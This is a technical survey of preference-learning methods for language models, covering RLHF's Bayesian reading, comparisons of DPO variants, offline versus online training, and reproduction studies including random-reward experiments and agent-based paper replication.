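In the three-answer example, a group with one copy of each answer has adjusted rewards of 1, 2 and 0 at the reference policy, and the loss is 0.309. At the optimal policy, the adjusted rewards all equal 1.329, and the loss is zero. The answers can come from an old version of the policy because the condition holds for every answer, however it was produced. On mathematical reasoning, Zhang and Zhang's method kept its accuracy when the answers came from increasingly outdated policies, while GRPO's accuracy fell.

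This fits Feynman's claim, but a published derivation is weak evidence of how the idea arose. Feynman began his lecture by observing that scientists write papers "to cover all the tracks" and leave out the wrong ideas they had first. The same condition led to at least one rival method, AGRO, which minimizes the variance of the adjusted rewards and has the same ideal optimum. It took an experiment to choose between the two methods, and AGRO lost accuracy in the test with outdated policies.

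### RLHF read as Bayesian inference

Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley argued in 2022 that RLHF with a KL penalty is better viewed as Bayesian inference than as reinforcement learning. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and normalizes the result. The tilted optimum has the same form:

$$\underbrace{\pi^*(y)}_{\text{posterior}} \;\propto\; \underbrace{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}_{\text{prior}}\;\underbrace{e^{r(y)/\beta}}_{\text{likelihood}}.$$

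Maximizing the RLHF objective then means finding the closest available policy to the posterior, as measured by KL divergence. Statisticians call this variational inference.

This reading leaves the numbers unchanged but separates choosing a target distribution from choosing a method to approximate it, a distinction that Korbak and colleagues emphasize. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and any other answer 0, and $\beta = 0.1$. The posterior then gives correct answers a probability of about 96%. Yet a hundred samples from the reference policy contain no correct answer about 90% of the time, so a method that only reweights those samples will usually fail to approximate the posterior.

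Fan uses this separation to compare training methods. One way to approach the posterior is to sample answers from the reference policy, weight each by $e^{r/\beta}$ and apply ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Fan proves that this minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$, whereas RLHF minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The framework also explains why practitioners first fine-tune a model on good examples, since the weighted samples are useful only if the starting model already produces some good answers. In Fan's experiments on Qwen3 models, methods with equally fine-grained learning signals made nearly identical updates when good answers were well represented, but different updates when they were not.

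These results pass Hunt's test because someone who knows the target and the sampling distribution can predict the failure without analysing a particular algorithm. They also pass a stricter test of usefulness, because a developer can learn from the explanation what to fix.

The Bayesian reading is less convincing as a justification of the KL penalty. Rawat writes that it makes the penalty a structural part of the inference problem instead of an ad hoc addition. But a reward is not normally the log-likelihood of any data, and Bayes' rule has no adjustable $\beta$, so Fan calls the exponential a "pseudo-likelihood". The reading explains what the penalty does, but it doesn't give a developer an independent reason to use it, because the choice of prior and likelihood already assumes that a policy should combine its earlier behavior with the reward in this way.

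Taken literally, the Bayesian reading can also lead to different advice from the optimization view. Zhang and Zhang periodically replace the reference policy with the current one and continue training on the same kind of reward. They prove that $T$ exact rounds with penalty $\beta$ give the same result as one round with penalty $\beta/T$. In the three-answer example, two rounds with $\beta = 1$ give the optimal policy for $\beta = 0.5$. A Bayesian would say this counts the same evidence twice, which is normally a mistake, while someone maximizing reward would consider it a sensible way to keep improving. In Zhang and Zhang's ablation, replacing the reference raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 32.96 to 46.58.

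Zhang and Zhang's rewards came from checking whether answers were correct, so extra rounds did not amplify an annotator's mistake. A reward model fitted to human comparisons is an uncertain estimate, and each extra round would give its errors more weight. The Bayesian objection is therefore more relevant to RLHF than to Zhang and Zhang's experiment, where they ignored it and still succeeded.

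## Controlled comparisons of preference-learning methods

A developer choosing a training method cares more about how well the trained model performs than about how the method was derived. Papers that introduce a new loss usually include a table of benchmark results in which the new loss scores best. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2025) examines more than ten variants of DPO and notes that each is claimed to outperform the original. The papers introducing these variants use different base models, preference data and evaluations, so a reader can't rank the methods by their published scores.

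### How a new loss can appear to win

A poorly tuned method can perform far below its best. ORPO and a similar method, ASFT, originally had no $\beta$. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) added a $\beta$ that scales the scores in both losses. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts and asked GPT-4o to compare its summaries with reference summaries. Tuning $\beta$ raised ORPO's win rate by 7.0 points and ASFT's by 43.4, from about 44% to 87.2%. Without $\beta$, ASFT had done not much better than the model before any preference training, which won 35.6% of comparisons.

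Trying more settings raises the best score even when the settings make no difference. Suppose 24 settings are equally good, and chance moves each measured score with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the 24 scores will then be about 1.9 points too high on average. The score of a baseline that researchers run once, with one random seed, has no such upward bias.

An extra training stage can have a larger effect than the choice of loss function. As published, ORPO combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage, while DPO starts from a model that has already been fine-tuned. Gorbatovski and colleagues compared them on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 questions on which GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers against reference answers. One-stage ORPO won 14.8% of comparisons and DPO won 23.4%. When they fine-tuned the model first and kept only the preference part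 of ORPO's loss, ORPO won 24.1%. The gap of nearly nine points came from the training stages, and someone who compared only the published methods would have credited it to DPO's loss.

Automated judges add another distortion because they tend to favour long answers. Zhao and colleagues cite a test in which models' win rates correlated at 0.96 with the number of distinct tokens in their answers. AlpacaEval 2 therefore also reports a length-controlled win rate, which statistically corrects for answer length. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, SimPO's lead over DPO depends on how long the models are trained, which judge is used and whether the win rate is length-controlled.

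| Passes through the data | Judge | Win rate | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | GPT-4 | length-controlled | 38.0 | 48.0 |
| Three | GPT-4 | length-controlled | 43.7 | 48.4 |
| Three | GPT-4 | raw | 43.9 | 44.6 |
| Three | Llama 3 70B | raw | 58.2 | 56.5 |

SimPO's ten-point lead shrinks to less than five points in the three-pass runs, which also had retuned settings, and almost disappears without the length correction. After three passes, DPO's answers were 24% longer than SimPO's, which probably helped DPO's raw scores. The standard error of a raw win rate is about 1.5 points, so neither of the last two rows shows a clear winner.

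### Eight losses in one pipeline

Gorbatovski and colleagues used about 651 GPU-days for comparisons that avoid most of these problems. They tested eight losses using the same two stages, supervised fine-tuning followed by training on a fixed set of preference pairs. For each loss they tried at least six values of $\beta$ and, with a few exceptions, four learning rates, then compared the best results.

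The losses differ in how they score an answer. DPO and several others use the ratio of the answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, SimPO uses the policy's probability alone, and ORPO and ASFT use the odds. They also differ in how they use these scores. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the preferred and rejected answers' scores, while a pointwise loss separately pushes the preferred answer's score up and the rejected answer's down.

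| Method | Type | Score | Summaries, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 8B | Mathematics, 14B | Best $\beta$, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | ratio | 91.2 | 26.8 | 32.8 | 0.003 |
| IPO | pairwise | ratio | 91.4 | 28.2 | 32.3 | 0.001 |
| SimPO | pairwise | probability | 91.6 | 27.7 | 31.5 | 1 |
| ORPO | pairwise | odds | 90.2 | 28.3 | 32.8 | 0.5 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | ratio | 92.6 | 23.2 | 30.8 | 0.003 |
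| NCA | pointwise | ratio | 91.8 | 23.2 | 30.8 | 0.0003 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | ratio | 91.4 | 23.2 | 31.0 | 0.0003 |
| ASFT | pointwise | odds | 87.2 | 20.8 | 30.8 | 0.1 |

The first result is a win rate, the second is a length-controlled win rate, and the third is average accuracy on six mathematics tests. The best $\beta$ varies by a factor of more than 3,000 because $\beta$ has a different scale in each loss, so comparing the losses at one shared value would have been very unfair.

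On summarization, the results range from 87.2% to 92.6%, and seven of the eight methods lie within 2.4 points of one another. With 500 test posts, each result has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the test can't rank those seven. On AlpacaEval 2 with the 8B model, the pairwise methods reach 26.8% to 28.3%, and the pointwise methods 20.8% to 23.2%. Among the pairwise methods, the choice of score makes little difference, and neither does the choice between DPO's logistic link and IPO's squared one, even though these two objectives have different optima.

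ORPO and ASFT use the same score but differ by more than seven points, which supports the view of Gorbatovski and colleagues that the type of ranking matters more than the score. They tested this view with a permutation test on AlpacaEval 2 results, where the four pairwise methods average 5.13 points more than the four pointwise ones. If the type of ranking made no difference, each of the 70 ways to choose four methods from eight would be equally likely to give the largest difference. The actual grouping gives the largest, so the p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014.

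With eight methods split evenly, this test cannot give a p-value below 0.014. It gives that value whenever every pairwise method beats every pointwise one, even if the gap is only a tenth of a point. Grouping the four best methods together always produces this minimum, so the result means little unless the researchers had a reason for the grouping before they saw the scores. All four measures reached 0.014 for the 8B model, but they evaluate the same trained models and so are not independent experiments. For the 3B model trained on the same data, two measures reached the minimum and the others gave 0.057 and 0.443.

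Experiments that changed only the type of ranking provide better support. Gorbatovski and colleagues took two further scores from the literature and put each into a pairwise and a pointwise loss. On mathematics with a 14B model, the pairwise version reached 31.6% with one score, compared with 29.2% for the pointwise version, and 28.4% with the other, compared with 27.5%. With a 7B model, the differences were only about 0.3 points. The results for the second score also limit the claim that scores are secondary. Even its pairwise version did worse than all four pointwise methods in the table, so a poor score can hurt performance more than the wrong type of ranking.

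The range of learning rates tested also leaves some doubt. In the 8B experiment, three of the four pointwise methods did best at the lowest rate that Gorbatovski and colleagues tried, so a still lower rate might have narrowed the gap. DPO and IPO did best at the highest rate, so they might have improved too with a higher one.

The proposed explanation starts from what happens when both scores for a prompt move together. Suppose the preferred answer has a score of 3 and the rejected one a score of 1. A logistic pairwise loss depends on their difference and equals 0.127. ASFT's loss with $\beta = 1$ is

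$$-\log\sigma(3) - \log\sigma(-1) \approx 1.362.$$

If both scores fall by 2, the pairwise loss doesn't change, but ASFT's loss drops to 0.627. The pointwise loss therefore rewards the model for shifting both scores together, which doesn't change the ranking. Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that this takes up capacity the model could have used for difficult pairs.

Cal-DPO fits this account. Gorbatovski and colleagues call it pointwise, but its loss contains DPO's pairwise term with $\beta$ fixed at 1, plus two penalties that pull the scores towards set levels. It still performs like the pointwise methods, which suggests that the pull towards set levels is what hurts performance.

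Gorbatovski and colleagues also trained tiny networks on artificial comparisons, repeating each setup 1,000 times. When neither half of the prompts had higher scores overall, all the losses did equally well. When one half had higher scores, pairwise losses did better in networks with about three hidden units, but this advantage vanished above four. This resembles the results on real models if summarization was easy for the 3B model and general instructions were too hard for it. But they do not measure the difficulty of the real tasks separately, so the explanation is hard to test.

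### Which parts of the variants help

Zhao and colleagues broke the variants in the same literature into seven components, then added them to DPO one at a time. They used Llama 3 8B Instruct and built the training pairs by sampling five answers to each prompt and keeping the ones a reward model ranked best and worst. The table gives the average change in four AlpacaEval 2 win rates, raw and length-controlled from each of two judges.

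| Component | Added to DPO | Added to DPO with length normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Length normalization | +1.76 | |
| Mixed reference policy | +0.04 | +1.59 |
| Scaling by uncertainty | +0.16 | +0.35 |
| Rejection sampling | +0.09 | −0.93 |
| Fixed margin | −0.74 | −0.51 |
| Squared link function | −1.71 | |
| Supervised fine-tuning loss | | −2.26 |

Length normalization divides each log ratio by the number of tokens in the answer. Uncertainty scaling multiplies the margin by a factor that depends on the reference model's uncertainty about the words in each pair. Rejection sampling selects training answers that resemble those of a better policy. Zhao and colleagues report an average of −1.21 for the squared link, but their four separate results average −1.71.

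Many of these changes are small compared with the standard errors, which are about 0.8 points for length-controlled win rates and 1.5 for raw ones. The table is more informative about combinations. A mixed reference policy adds almost nothing by itself but adds 1.59 points after length normalization, while rejection sampling goes from neutral to harmful. A paper that adds a component to plain DPO may therefore reach a different conclusion from one that adds it to a stronger baseline.

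The mixed reference policy came from rewriting a known loss. SimPO's fixed margin $\gamma$ improves SimPO but hurt DPO when Zhao and colleagues added it. They noticed that the margin has the same effect as an imaginary reference policy that favours every preferred answer by the same factor. Rewriting the margin this way left SimPO unchanged, but it suggested a family of losses that nobody had tried, in which the imaginary policy is mixed with the real one. With a weight of $\alpha$ on the real policy, $\alpha = 0$ gives SimPO and $\alpha = 1$ gives DPO with length normalization. An intermediate value did better than either, raising the length-controlled win rate from 44.3% at $\alpha = 1$ to 47.5%.

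Zhao and colleagues rewrote ORPO's preference term and showed that it is close to DPO with length normalization, no reference policy and a $\beta$ that varies with the example. They say the literature had missed this, although SimPO later presented length normalization as one of its main ideas. The approximation is good only when the two answers have similar probabilities. For normalized probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, the approximate margin is 0.77 and ORPO's is 0.81. For 0.9 and 0.5, the margins are 1.18 and 2.20.

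The combined method, RainbowPO, uses length normalization, the mixed reference and scaling by uncertainty. It reached a length-controlled win rate of 51.7%, against 48.4% for SimPO. About one point of the improvement over DPO came from adjusting the learning-rate warmup rather than the loss. Zhao and colleagues also chose the components and settings using the same benchmark as the final comparison, so selection may account for some of RainbowPO's lead. They acknowledge the limitation of testing one base model on one benchmark.

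Like Gorbatovski and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues found that performance fell when the supervised fine-tuning loss stayed in the preference stage. This may explain why ORPO ranks so differently in the two papers. The published version, which includes that loss, came last of seven methods in the one-pass comparison by Zhao and colleagues, with the same 22.9% as the model before training. ORPO shared first place in the experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues, who removed the loss and tuned $\beta$.

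### Testing the equivalence of RLHF and DPO

Swamy and colleagues compared offline and online training on Reddit summaries with Pythia models. They used DPO's loss for both, to rule out differences between optimizers, and changed where the training answers came from. Their theorems imply that sampling new answers should bring no benefit when the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards.

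Swamy and colleagues trained the offline version of DPO on human comparisons. For the online version, they first trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and adding a single output layer. The policy then wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. Both versions used the same hyperparameters and number of training steps, and the team repeated the experiment with three seeds. They also tuned offline DPO until it scored well above the results in earlier papers.

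Online training still performed clearly better. It even improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without any further human judgements, and by more than a second pass of offline training did. GPT-4o judged the summaries, but its preferences can't fully explain the result, because online training also scored higher on the mathematical objective from the theory.

This benchmark win contradicted the equivalence proof's prediction, which meant that at least one of the theorems' conditions fails in practice. The proof was useful here mainly because its wrong prediction let researchers look for the cause by changing one condition at a time.

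The experiment does not reproduce the theorems' setting exactly. A reward model with its own output layer may not express the same functions as a policy. Keeping only the best and worst of 25 summaries also treats the reward model's ranking as certain, which can push the policy further than RLHF's optimum would. These differences could account for part of the gap.

### Explanations that Swamy and colleagues tested

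The labels in this experiment came from a reward model fitted to the old comparisons, so they added no information about human preferences. This weakens the natural explanation that answers from the current policy are more informative than old ones.

Online methods might instead keep the policy closer to its reference. Swamy and colleagues used the same regularization for both versions and still found a gap. They also cite earlier work in which adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO did not fully close it.

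Redundant examples might make optimization easier, just as extra digits make a Sudoku easier even if it already has only one solution. In a test of this idea, adding new prompts and nearly tripling the online training data barely changed the win rate.

Reward models might also benefit more than policies from varied data. Swamy and colleagues built a narrow dataset in which the starting policy wrote every summary and GPT-4o judged them. Online training still improved the policy that offline DPO had produced from these data.

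The remaining possible explanation was that reward models generalize better to unfamiliar answers. Swamy and colleagues compared an ordinary reward model with two policies trained to serve as reward models, one with a reference policy (DPO's implicit reward) and one without. The ordinary model predicted held-out human choices best, and DPO's implicit reward did worst. The ranking was the same when each model picked the best of many new summaries. Since the models already differed on familiar data, unfamiliar answers could not be the root cause of the difference.

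### Checking and producing answers

Swamy and colleagues propose that a good reward model is easier to learn than a good policy because checking an answer is often simpler than producing one. For example, checking a path through a maze only requires seeing whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while walking the maze requires knowing which way to turn at every junction.

This can be true even when the reward model and the policy are equally large. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complicated ones, so a simple reward may take less data to learn. Reinforcement learning then only has to search policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas DPO searches all policies. DPO's implicit reward has the same difficulty, because it is made of the policy's token probabilities, which already depend on how each partial answer could continue.

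Swamy and colleagues found that reward models much smaller than the policy chose summaries about as well as reward models of the same size as the policy. This is some evidence that online training has an advantage because checking a summary is easier than writing one. They also predicted that the advantage would disappear where checking was no easier than writing, and tested this in two ways.

In one test, the model wrote summaries of only two words, so there was little to plan. Online training improved the win rate by about one point at most. The other test replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score that counts how many words of a summary appear in the same order in a human-written reference. A perfect checker would have to contain every reference summary, and could then generate summaries by copying them. Online training brought no improvement. These results also suggest that keeping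 the best and worst of 25 samples was not enough to produce the original gap, since the same procedure helped little or not at all here.

A clear online advantage on tasks like these would have contradicted the hypothesis. So would an advantage that persisted with unlimited human comparisons, because enough data would determine the best policy directly. When Swamy and colleagues varied the amount of data, the gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points. They suggest that the full dataset is far too small for the gap to close. That may be right, but the prediction remains untested. Seeing the gap begin to shrink on a much larger dataset would be better evidence.

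### Replies and rival explanations

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) present the most direct challenge in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They prove that a policy can check answers accurately without learning to produce correct ones. For its implicit reward to separate right from wrong answers by a margin $\delta$, the policy's chance of answering correctly need not grow by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = \beta = 1$ the factor is about 2.7, so a model that starts with a one-in-a-billion chance of giving a correct answer can become a perfect checker and still almost never give one.

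One experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward was higher for the correct route in 99.3% of unseen comparisons, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model, but the policy that defines the implicit reward could not produce any correct routes.

Razin and colleagues instead blame the wording of answers. An ordinary reward model scores an internal representation that largely reflects meaning, while an implicit reward depends on the probability of each word. Raising the probability of one wording can lower that of another with the same meaning, because the probabilities of all next words must sum to one. In a controlled test, they trained both kinds of model to prefer answers that agreed with a statement. Both were perfect on the original answers,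 and the ordinary model remained so on paraphrases, but there the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time.

In tests on real preference data, implicit rewards were also less reliable than ordinary reward models when Razin and colleagues paraphrased or translated the answers, but they did as well or better when the subject changed from general conversation to mathematics or code. We would not expect this pattern if policies were broadly unable to act as checkers.

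These results weaken part of Swamy and colleagues' case, since DPO's less accurate implicit reward may have a cause other than the difficulty of generating answers. They do not refute the claim about policies. In the Hamiltonian test, offline training produced an excellent checker that was useless as a generator, so a second stage could still turn checking ability into better answers. The wording explanation could also account for the ROUGE-L result, because that score rewards particular words and a reward model that generalizes by meaning would lose its advantage. To separate the accounts, researchers would need a task on which ordinary and implicit rewards are equally accurate and the policy can sometimes find a correct answer. If online training still did better on that task, wording could not be the reason.

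Shi and colleagues support the idea that rewards can take less data to learn. In their example, a reward could depend on any of $d$ features but depends on only $k$ of them. With $n$ comparisons, DPO's error is at least proportional to $d/n$, while a reward model designed to select a few relevant features can reduce it to about $k \log d / n$. For $d = 1{,}000$ and $k = 5$, the numerators are 1,000 and about 35, ignoring constants and smaller factors. With unlimited data, both methods would find the right answer and the gap would close, as Swamy and colleagues predict for the gap they study. The proof concerns a simple linear model, so experiments are needed to show whether language models learn rewards in the same way.

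Shi and colleagues also find that online DPO can beat both RLHF and offline DPO when the reward model and policy match but neither can express the true solution. Their online method receives new labels that follow people's true preferences, so this result does not explain a gap that appears when a fixed reward model supplies the labels.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) argues that the first batch of comparisons improves the policy, which then produces more useful answers to compare in the next batch. Offline training can't benefit in this way because its answers come from a fixed policy. The argument assumes fresh feedback on the new answers, for example from an AI judge, so it describes a second possible benefit of online training that Swamy and colleagues deliberately excluded.

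When online training outperforms offline training, the gain may come from using answers written by a more current model, from new preference judgements, or from both. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) offers a way to study the first by varying how many training steps pass before the model that writes the answers receives the latest parameters. Running the same comparison twice, once with fresh judgements and once with a fixed reward model, would show how much of the gain comes from new information about what people prefer.

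## Reproduction attempts and what they find

Swamy and colleagues measured the gap between offline and online training on one family of models and one dataset. Their results alone can't show whether other researchers would find the same gap. An attempt to repeat a result like this can ask three different questions:

- Rerunning: does the released code give the reported numbers?
- Rebuilding: can an outsider obtain the result by working from the paper?
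- Transfer: does the conclusion hold for other models and data?

Transfer to new settings matters most for judging whether a result is a conceptual advance, because an advance has to help people in cases the original paper did not test. Successfully rerunning a paper's code shows only that the code produces the reported numbers, and it repeats any bug in that code. Rebuilding the method from the paper can expose the bug and show whether the paper contains enough for others to use the idea. If a conclusion fails on new models, the original result may still be true, but fewer people can use it. A 2026 NeurIPS call for papers similarly lists the reproduction of published claims separately from their generalizability.

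### Rebuilding RLHF

In 2020 OpenAI published an influential demonstration of RLHF that trained models to summarize Reddit posts. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reimplemented it in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, using Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each size with four random seeds and used one learning rate throughout, whereas OpenAI had tuned the rate for each stage. The original result held in this different model family. Larger models again did better, with the three sizes of reward model agreeing with human choices 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9% of the time. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9B model's summaries to human-written ones in nearly 80% of comparisons.

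Huang and colleagues document more than 20 implementation details, some of which they had to infer from OpenAI's code and released model. One is how training programs pad short texts to a common length. Developers often use the end-of-text marker as the padding. The program ignores padding when it computes the loss, so it also ignores the marker at the real end of a text, and the model never learns to stop writing.

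OpenAI's paper gives the size of the initial random weights in the reward model's output layer as $1/(d+1)$, where $d$ is the width of the model, but the code uses $1/\sqrt{d+1}$. Huang and colleagues call this a typo, but the two agree if the paper means the variance and the code the standard deviation. In that case, someone who took the paper's value as the standard deviation would start a model of width 2,048 with weights about 45 times too small.

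Two of the four 1B runs failed even though they reached a higher RLHF objective than the other two. GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time, and one of the models ran its words together without spaces. Their KL divergences from the reference were about 50 and 85, which at $\beta = 0.05$ lowered the objective by only 2.5 and 4.25 points. A team that ran a single seed would have had an even chance of seeing one of these failures and might have blamed the method.

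Huang and colleagues also found that DPO's implicit reward predicted human choices less accurately than ordinary reward models did, at all three model sizes and with all four seeds. They did not tune DPO separately, which may account for part of the gap. Swamy and colleagues found a similar result, but they also used Pythia models and Reddit summaries, so it is weak evidence that the finding holds for other models and tasks. Razin and colleagues found exceptions in mathematics and code.

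Early failures to reproduce a method can make it look worse than it is. DPO appeared in May 2023, but Lambert says in *Lecture 6* that it took people until about that autumn to find the data and settings that made it work.

### Re-testing reasoning models

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, re-evaluated released models that other teams had trained to solve mathematics problems, many with GRPO or similar methods. They did not repeat the training, so their study can reveal faulty measurements but not how much a method's results vary between training runs.

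Many of the original papers relied on AIME, an American school math competition. The benchmark has 30 questions for each year, so one question changes a score by 3.3 percentage points. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models with 20 random seeds each, scores on the 2024 questions varied by up to 15 points. Running the same model on a different computing cluster changed its score by up to 8 points. One model scored 22.2% with one evaluation program and 17.7% with another.

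They then evaluated all the models in the same way, averaging ten runs on each AIME exam and three on OlympiadBench, a larger set of competition problems. The first and sixth rows of the table are untrained starting points, and the rows after each are models that other teams trained from it with reinforcement learning.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 28.7 | 22.3 | 52.4 |
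| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 53.2 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 | 53.9 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 56.5 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 20.7 | 8.7 | 29.0 |
| LIMR | 30.7 | 7.8 | 39.3 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 | 43.8 |

The Open-RS models' reported gains of 10–15% almost disappear in Hochlehnert and colleagues' re-evaluation. They conclude that among the models trained from R1-Distill 1.5B, only DeepScaleR improved robustly. This seems too harsh on FastCuRL. Their chart shows the improvements falling within the spread of the starting model's individual runs, but an average of ten runs is much more precise than a single run. FastCuRL gained 7.6 points on AIME 2024, with a standard error of about 2.0. It gained 4.7 points on AIME 2025 with a similar error, which is borderline given how many comparisons the study makes. FastCuRL also did slightly better than DeepScaleR on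 OlympiadBench.

LIMR gained 10 points on AIME 2024 and lost about one on AIME 2025, which Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret as overfitting by reinforcement learning. But Qwen2.5-Math already scored 12 points lower on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 exam before any reinforcement learning. The 2025 exam may be harder, or the model may have seen the 2024 questions during its original training. LIMR also gained 10 points on OlympiadBench, so its improvement was not confined to one exam.

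Hochlehnert and colleagues also tested a claim that training for reasoning makes a model's answers less diverse, so that it solves fewer problems when given several attempts. They found no consistent decline. But DeepScaleR's advantage over its starting model on AIME 2024 fell from 9.0 points with one attempt to 0.2 with ten, which suggests that training mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve with enough attempts.

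### Gains from random rewards

If training mostly brings out abilities a model already has, the reward may not need to carry much information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math 7B with GRPO, using progressively worse rewards. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| Answers that earn a reward | Gain on MATH-500, points |
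|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Selected incorrect answers | 24.1 |
| Half of all answers, at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

The uninformative rewards did not help most of the Llama and OLMo models in the study, and they made some worse. Shao and colleagues then tried two published methods on a wider range of models. One rewards agreement with the model's majority answer on the test questions, and the other trains on a single labelled example. Both consistently improved Qwen models but, with few exceptions, did not improve others. A team that repeated either experiment only on Qwen models would have confirmed the result without learning that it rarely held for other models.

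In theory, random rewards should have no effect on average, because the updates cancel, as they do in the proof about linear SPIN. Shao and colleagues left the mechanism behind the gain from random rewards open in the first version of their paper, but in their February 2026 revision they attribute the gain to clipping, which proofs about GRPO often leave out.

Clipping affects likely tokens asymmetrically. With a typical limit of 20%, GRPO ignores updates that would raise a token's probability once it has risen by more than 20% since the model generated the batch, and updates that would lower it once it has fallen by more than 20%. A token with a probability of 90% can't rise by 20%, so clipping never blocks updates that raise it, but the token can fall far enough for clipping to block some that lower it. Random rewards therefore tend to make likely tokens even likelier. If this explanation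 is right, the gain from random rewards should vanish when the policy takes one update per batch, because clipping then has no effect.

Shao and colleagues think training amplifies Qwen2.5-Math's tendency to write Python code while reasoning, without running it. The model did this in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% afterwards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. But this shift can explain only part of the improvement. If both accuracies had stayed the same, using code in 90% of answers would have raised overall accuracy to 57.6%, and using it in every answer would have raised it to 60.9%. Training with random rewards raised it to 70.8%, so something else must have improved too.

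A possible cause is data leakage, in which information about the test reaches the training data. In 2023 Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan surveyed the sciences that use machine learning and found that leakage affected at least 294 studies in 17 fields. Leakage is hard to rule out in language models, because developers train them on enormous collections of text that may include published test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable reinforcement learning results to leakage, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that uninformative rewards activate memorized answers. To study the mechanism, the second paper treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This partly assumes the conclusion, because a model that had learned to reason better would also correctly answer some questions it had previously got wrong.

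AIME 2025 provides better evidence because its questions are newer than the training data of all the models Shao and colleagues tested. Random and incorrect rewards each raised Qwen's score on the 2024 exam by 10.2 points. On the 2025 exam, the gains from every reward except correct labels ranged from −0.4 to 4.5 points. Leakage of the 2024 questions would produce this pattern, but so would a harder 2025 exam. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports experiments on random rewards using training data not listed among Qwen2.5-Math's sources. This helps rule out memorized training questions, but not leaked test questions.

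Leakage and clipping can both be part of the explanation. Clipping strengthens whatever the model is already likely to write, which could be a memorized answer or a useful habit. Testing the model on a large set of new problems, no harder than the old ones, would help distinguish memorized answers from useful habits.

### How often outsiders succeed

These cases involve a few prominent results, so they are weak evidence of how often reproduction works in machine learning as a whole. Edward Raff made an early estimate in 2019 by trying to implement the methods of 255 papers without using their authors' code. He succeeded with 162, or 64%. Papers were more likely to be reproducible if they were easy to read, specified their hyperparameters, and had fewer equations per page. His estimate depends on one researcher's skill and choice of papers, most of which predate the era of large language models.

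AI agents now make larger studies possible. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, the researchers set a result to reproduce, a tolerance and a computing budget in advance. A separate model graded the logs and outputs rather than the agents' own reports.

| What the papers' authors released | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|
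| Code, data and trained models | 41% |
| Code and data | 27% |
| No code | 15% |

The first row shows why a failed attempt by an agent is poor evidence against a paper. Salunkhe and colleagues had checked that the necessary files were available, yet every agent failed on most of these papers. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, and the most common mistake was implementing a method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. The agents' results aren't directly comparable with Raff's 64%, because the papers and the standards of success differed.

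The success rate also depends on who chooses the target. Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, used an agent that sets its own targets from a paper's claims. According to the summary *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, the agent matched all 158 targets in 12 runs on four papers, but it derived different targets from the same paper in repeated runs. Salunkhe and colleagues fixed the target beforehand, and their agents succeeded in 73 of 400 attempts.

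*ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) collects the problems people report on GitHub when they try to run a paper's code. These reports show what stops a rerun in practice, but not whether the paper's conclusion is right.

### The ICML 2026 challenge

The largest effort so far took place in the summer of 2026. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, a guide for participating agents, set the goal of reproducing the major claims of every paper at that year's ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Over 19 days, 1,221 participants and their agents examined 2,226 papers. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that an automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers. The judge counted 266 papers (12%) as fully reproduced, and 23% had at least one claim falsified or contested. Many of the remaining cases were inconclusive because files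 were missing or the tests were too small.

Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. A participant in a discussion hosted by Hugging Face described a disagreement over a mathematical corollary that covers a range of values including its endpoint, 2/3. One agent tested four values up to 0.5, while the other tested the endpoint and found a counterexample. The same judge model accepted both reports, so the claim was officially both verified and false. Human reviewers also found that some claimed falsifications were wrong.

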